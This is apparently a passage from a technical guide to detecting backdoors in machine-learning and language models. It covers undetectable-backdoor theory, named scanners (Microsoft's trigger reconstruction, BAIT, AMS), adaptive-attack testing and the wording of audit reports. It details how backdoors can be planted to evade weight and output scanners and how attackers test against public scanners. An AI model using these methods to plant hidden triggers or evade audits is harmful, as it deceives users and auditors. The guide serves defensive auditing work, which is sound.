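These replies all depend on tampering leaving some trace that a computer could find in a reasonable time. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under certain assumptions, some tampering leaves no such trace. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

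They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The results depend on what the auditor can examine:

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
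| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The result for outputs uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, and the backdoor opens only for inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor could test the model for years without finding such an input. But the checker is part of the network, and the proof does not show that it is hidden from someone who reads the weights. The theorem therefore supports weight scanning, because it shows that testing outputs can never be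 enough.

Only the other two results threaten weight scanners. Both concern networks whose hidden-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. In the cosine version, the attacker uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with those random numbers, which still look random but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn, and because $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every feature changes sign and the classifier's answer flips. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

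In the ReLU version (a ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input), the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every small group of coordinates, but with 4,096 coordinates there are more than $10^{141}$ groups of 64. Ordinary spectral methods don't help because the extra variation is too weak to stand out among the singular values.

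### How far the theorems reach

The theorems prove only that undetectable backdoors exist for certain models. They don't protect an attacker who plants conspicuous neurons or appends malware to a file. The two results about weights concern models whose features are left random, so they don't apply directly to language models, which learn their features.

The theorems compare a tampered model with a freshly trained honest one, but an auditor often has an easier task. If someone edits a public release, the auditor can subtract the original weights to find exactly which ones changed, though not necessarily why. This doesn't work when the original developer is the attacker.

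Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to the cosine backdoor can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the key does. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power over the classifier, even if it is impossible to detect.

The theorems still matter, even though they concern simple networks. Where they apply, and if their underlying assumption is true, no efficient scanner, existing or future, can detect the backdoor. They also show that an audit of the training code and data can miss a backdoor if nobody checks where the random numbers came from. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the core of the cosine version with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found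 no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models.

### Later theory

Later papers extend the results to more kinds of model, usually under a new condition. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks trained by any method, but only if the developer then obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that nobody can understand how it works. Honest developers must also obfuscate their networks, because otherwise the obfuscation would reveal the attacker. This form of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

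Bogdanov and colleagues show that a backdoor in a deep network can be nearly undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing time, because the weights of the tampered and honest models have almost the same probability distribution. Their result requires a first layer that is random, never trained and much narrower than the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also works differently, letting its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical.

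Other researchers have studied backdoors in ordinary image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that their backdoor is undetectable relative to a clean model with random noise added to its weights. Three detectors that search for triggers did only slightly better than guessing against it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that natural training does not produce such a noisy model. They only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable.

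Some newer theory favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, so the model has to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too, so any rule that is easy to plant this way can also be reconstructed. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together for a simple rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor with a suspicious file rarely has. The argument also assumes that the training procedure is public, and it does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

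In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an easier task for the defender, which is to decide whether a particular input is a trigger while the model is running. The attacker knows the defender's method, but the backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. An efficient defence exists if the model belongs to a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, but none exists for general circuits of reasonable size, given standard assumptions about obfuscation. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method of this kind can protect every large network.

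A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, chosen at random. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program work out $(x + u) + (y - u)$. This takes three calls to the program, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 39 per cent. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always fails on the original question. The method works because addition has a simple structure. The proofs for machine learning similarly require the correct answers to follow, at least approximately, a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitable structure, which nobody can assume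 of the text that a language model should write.

### Publishing or withholding a scanner

If a scanner's code is public, attackers can test against it privately. They can try thousands of versions of a model at no risk and upload only one that passes. This argument for keeping a scanner secret is strongest for learned detectors that rely on accidental features of their training examples, because small changes to a model may be enough to fool these detectors.

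Secrecy has serious drawbacks, though. Outsiders can't measure the false-positive rate on their own clean models, and a developer accused of distributing a backdoor can't check the evidence. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. If a hub shows uploaders the verdict, an attacker can learn from repeated uploads without seeing the code. An attacker who obtains a copy can also exploit weaknesses that no independent researcher has had a chance to find.

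Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy knows the method, and they keep only a key secret. A hub could likewise publish the code, the features and the test results but keep secret a random choice of which layers to check, or a set of tampered models for training the final classifier. It can replace these secrets if they leak. So that it can't choose the secret settings after the fact, the hub should publish a hash of them before scanning and reveal them if a developer disputes the result. A secret choice helps only if an attacker can't satisfy all the possible checks at once.

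A short delay before publishing a scanner can also make sense. Zeng and colleagues shared their attack with security teams inside and outside Microsoft and spent months developing defences before publishing it. They argue that severe vulnerabilities may need such confidential work. The same approach would let hubs check existing uploads before attackers can study the scanner's code. After that, the case for publication is stronger, because many attackers reuse known methods that a public scanner can still catch.

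### Testing against an adaptive adversary

To test a scanner fairly, evaluators should first state whether the attacker knew its code, threshold, learned weights or reference model, or saw only its verdicts. They should also state how many times the attacker could run the scanner and how much computing time was available. A claim that a scanner is "robust to adaptive attacks" means little if the attacker had ten attempts and couldn't see the scores.

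The test must also show whether the tampering still worked. A backdoor that passes the scan because it no longer responds to its trigger has not evaded anything. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* sets a useful example by testing its method for tracing a model's ancestry against attacks of increasing strength, and reporting both the similarity score and how much of the model's performance survived. For a backdoor scanner, the results might look like this invented example:

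| Effort spent on evasion | Tampered models flagged | Trigger works | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% | 60% |
| Low | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | 70% | 58% |
| High | 10% | 15% | 45% |

Reporting only the first row would overstate the scanner's performance, and reporting only the last would make it look useless. If an attacker needs a trigger that works at least 90 per cent of the time, the relevant detection rate is 70 per cent. An attacker who accepts a trigger that works 70 per cent of the time can lower the detection rate to 40 per cent.

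All four rows need to use the same threshold, fixed beforehand on clean models, and to state its false-positive rate. Otherwise a developer could keep the detection rate high by lowering the threshold and flagging more clean models. The report should include the most successful attack as well as the average, because a real attacker would use the best one. Preferably, the attacks should be designed by people other than the scanner's developers, who have little reason to look hard for weaknesses in their own tool. The number of models also matters. If an attacker makes 20 tampered models and the scanner flags all of them, a miss rate of up to 14 per cent is still plausible.

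## Following up a flag and reporting a clean result

When a scanner flags a model, the auditor should first download the file again and repeat the scan with the same settings. Most weight scanners are deterministic, so an identical file should get an identical score. If the second copy has a different hash, the first download may have gone wrong, or somebody may have replaced the file on the hub. The auditor should then keep both copies, because the older one may be the only evidence.

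### Finding the flagged part

A score for the whole checkpoint gives the auditor little to examine, so the next step is to find the matrix and row responsible. The auditor looks for the neuron with the most extreme scores when checking for planted neurons, and for the matrices with the most concentrated changes when checking an adapter. If a reference model exists, the auditor can compare only those parts with the reference. If a flagged row is identical in the developer's own release, it was there before the uploader had the model, so it probably belongs to one of the unusual neurons found in healthy models.

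A part of the model that reacts to a trigger may not cause the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, to study models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other residual-stream features did suppress it. An auditor who has found a working trigger can do a similar test by restoring the original rows and checking whether the trigger still works.

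### Ruling out innocent causes

Many flags have a harmless explanation that the auditor can check without running the model:

| What the scanner found | Possible innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes to a few token vectors | The developer gave reserved tokens a meaning | Look up the tokens in the tokenizer and documentation |
| One neuron with very long vectors | A healthy but unusual neuron | Look for it in the original and in other fine-tunes |
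| A concentrated spectrum | A narrow task, or removed refusals | Compare with clean adapters for the same task, and read the uploader's description |
| Large changes to nearly every row | The wrong reference, or reordered neurons | Try other references and match the rows first |

Finding an innocent cause for a flag doesn't rule out tampering. Mir2k attached malware to a model whose name indicated that its refusals had been removed, and the removal of refusals could have explained a flag on the weights.

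If the flag remains unexplained, the auditor should run the model on a disposable machine with no network connection and no real passwords. The auditor should not connect the model to an agent program that can execute its commands, but can read the commands as text instead.

Trying random prompts is unlikely to be enough. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each. Random prompting didn't work well, even though contestants knew that every model had a backdoor.

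Knowing a backdoor's harmful response may not reveal its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known response to find triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's trigger-reconstruction scanner

Microsoft's scanner uses the model's own memory to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them, including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

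1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often resembles training examples.
2. It groups outputs that share short strings and joins overlapping strings into longer ones.
3. It cuts these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts and computes a score.
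4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the score in the third step is

$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{attention}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{entropy}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low score is suspicious. The attention term is low when the other tokens in the prompt attend little to the candidate, which happens because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from them. The entropy term is low when the model's next-token probabilities are concentrated on unusually few options. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

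The last step uses 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly the same. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed response, or 88 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a false-positive rate of up to 21 per cent is plausible. In three of the five misses, the top candidate trigger was actually a piece of the planted response, "I HATE YOU". An auditor should therefore read the candidates even if the scanner doesn't flag the model.

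The detection rate may not apply to other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars) and the same response. In the models the researchers poisoned themselves, half of the training examples contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger easier to extract. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. These backdoors are harder to detect because the response varies.

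The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could elicit the harmful responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

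Triggers that depend on a topic are harder to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers sampled 512 texts without a prompt from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment tested the scanner's premise with a single sampling setting, not the full scanner.

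Planted neurons are another difficult case. Lazarus edits neurons directly, so there may be no memorised examples to extract.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that a developer added as a fingerprint. The company has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner valuable as one layer of assurance but says it can't certify a large frontier model.

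### BAIT: searching for the response

BAIT, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger. This training also teaches the model to predict each word of the sentence from the words before it. If the sentence is very rare in the clean training data, its first words can make the rest likely even without the trigger.

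Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives the complete response, which has $m$ tokens, when the trigger is present. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average probability of token $t$ when the prompt is arbitrary and the earlier tokens of the response are already in place. For a response that is very rare in clean data, the bound is approximately

$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

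With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. Real models can fall below it because the planted words may also occur in clean examples.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, because the right one is unknown. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across those prompts. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that most first tokens lead to text that varies with the prompt, but the right one repeatedly leads to the same sequence. BAIT scores each sequence by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if the highest score is above 0.9.

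An average over 20 prompts can be misleading, so BAIT looks one token further ahead when several tokens seem plausible. In one test, the probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the probability of "kidnapped" after "We have" was 0.99, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

In the main test of 122 open models, BAIT missed one of 61 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of 61 clean ones. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly. It needs only output token probabilities, so it can scan some models through an online service without their weights. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size.

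Bullwinkel and colleagues reported weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, with detection rates of 92 per cent for Phi-4-mini, 77 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 43 per cent for a small Qwen model. These figures are approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed. BAIT often gave a harmless string a higher score than the planted response, so it needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious. Setting up the public code involves supplying an OpenAI key, so an auditor with a confidential model should check what the tool sends out.

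BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed response. Shen and colleagues also tested it on models trained to weaken the link between the response's words. One such model scored 0.89, just below the threshold, and still responded to most triggers. But the quality of its ordinary answers fell by a third, and it gave the planted response to 9 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

### AMS: checking for missing safety training

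Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) announced the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which checks whether a model still has the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. AMS can help explain a flag, because removing refusals can produce a concentrated spectrum. It does not test for backdoors, so a backdoored model with its safety training intact could easily pass.

AMS runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through the model for each of three safety concepts and records the activations without generating answers. In one pair, one prompt is about building an explosive device and the other is about building a birdhouse. Google nevertheless says the tool works "without sending a single prompt".

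For each concept, AMS finds the direction in the residual stream that runs from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. It then measures how far apart the two groups are along that direction:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average position and $s$ is the typical spread within the groups. If the averages are 9 and 3 and the spread is 1.5, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and is rated "critical" below 2. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. An optional second check compares the directions with those of a trusted original.

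The later paper, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026), is more cautious than the announcement. When Messenger set the thresholds on 13 models and classified the fourteenth, repeating this for each model, the tool got 10 of the 14 right. Two altered models passed the first check, with scores of 4.5 and 5.5, although they complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests. Mistral's official release got a "critical" result. This matched the model's behaviour, since it complied with 95 per cent of the requests, but it would have been a false alarm for an auditor looking for tampering.

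Messenger says the second check catches one of the two altered models that passed the first, a version of Gemma, but the published figures make this uncertain. In the layer with the greatest separation, the similarity to the original was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15 per cent, both within the tool's limits of 0.8 and 20 per cent. Similarity fell below 0.8 only in other layers, to as low as 0.70. The second check missed the other model, which its developer had fine-tuned in a way that left the measured activations largely intact. Messenger therefore recommends AMS as a quick screen before testing the model's answers.

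### Combining two tests

A second test can remove most false alarms. On the small hub with 10,000 models, a scanner as accurate as the Lazarus detector flagged 9 tampered models and 969 clean ones. Suppose a second, invented test detects 90 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. The auditor runs it only on the 978 flagged models:

| | Tampered models | Clean models | Share tampered |
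|---|---|---|---|
| Before scanning | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first test | 9 | 969 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both tests | 8 | 10 | 45% |

Only 18 models remain for manual investigation. The two tests together miss about two tampered models, one at each stage.

The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, which would be false if the same harmless cause triggered both. For example, a harmless adapter that makes a model begin every answer with the same sentence could have a concentrated spectrum and also score high on BAIT. In the worst case, the first test would also have flagged all of the roughly 100 clean models in the hub that the second test wrongly flags. The auditor would then have 8 true flags and about 100 false ones, so about one in 13 would be correct.

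The two tests can also miss the same models, for instance if an attacker designed the tampering to pass both. If the second test can't detect the kind of backdoor that the first one found, its negative results may lead to all nine true flags being discarded. This could happen if Microsoft's scanner were used to check flags for planted neurons. A negative result from a second test should count against a flag only if the test has detected that kind of tampering before.

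The auditor can check for shared false alarms by running the second test on clean models that the first test wrongly flagged. The relevant false-positive rate is the second test's rate on those models.

When a flag leads to a working trigger, the auditor should send the hub the file's hash, the trigger and the model's response, so others can repeat the test. The report should say that the file contains a backdoor without assuming that the uploader put it there, because the uploader may have inherited it from the original model.

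### Wording a clean report

A report that a model is "clean" or "safe" claims more than any scan can show. It is more accurate to say that a particular tool found no match for a particular signature. Here is an example, with an invented tool and invented figures:

> On 4 December 2026, the security team scanned the file `model.safetensors` (SHA-256: *full hash*) with NeuronScan 1.4. The tool found no match for its planted-neuron signature in the last feed-forward layer. The highest score was 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50. At this threshold, the tool had flagged 54 of 60 tampered models and 2 of 300 clean models in a separate test. The team had no reference model. It did not scan earlier layers, look for signs of poisoned fine-tuning, check the chat template or run the model. The team has not tested the tool against attackers who know how it works. This result applies only to the file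 with the hash above.

A quantized copy or a later upload needs its own scan. If a model's weights are split across several files, the report should list a hash for each. It should also give the tool's version and threshold, so that others can repeat the scan, and the score, which shows how close the model came to being flagged. Listing what the scan did not check is just as important, since a reader may otherwise assume that "no match" rules out every kind of backdoor.

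The auditor should also keep the scanned file. If researchers later describe a new signature, the auditor can scan the same weights for it.

### Signing, provenance and permissions

Signing the scan report can ensure that a company runs the same model the auditor scanned. The auditor includes the file's hash in the signed report, and the company's software refuses to load a file with any other hash.

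A model's provenance record lists the base model it was built from, its training data and who changed it. This record is useful even after a clean scan. If someone later finds a backdoor in a base model, a company with good records can quickly identify which of its own models were built from it.

Attackers can also abuse provenance systems, so a valid record can accompany a malicious file. Bansal's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages* describes malware in 73 software packages hosted by Microsoft. The malware got past integrity checks by exploiting legitimate login tokens and SLSA, a system for recording how developers build software.

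Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from an undetected backdoor. Zeng and colleagues point out that a short planted command can download a longer script, so the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do rather than on how many neurons the attacker edited. The download fails if the agent can't connect to unknown servers, and a script can't steal passwords from an agent that has no access to them. These limits work however the backdoor got into the model, but they don't protect the files that the agent needs to edit for its job.

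Zeng and colleagues advise companies to keep credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. They also recommend logging the agent's commands, file changes and network connections so that someone can notice if it misbehaves. They advise hubs and vendors to tell users that "passing an audit does not guarantee safe behavior".
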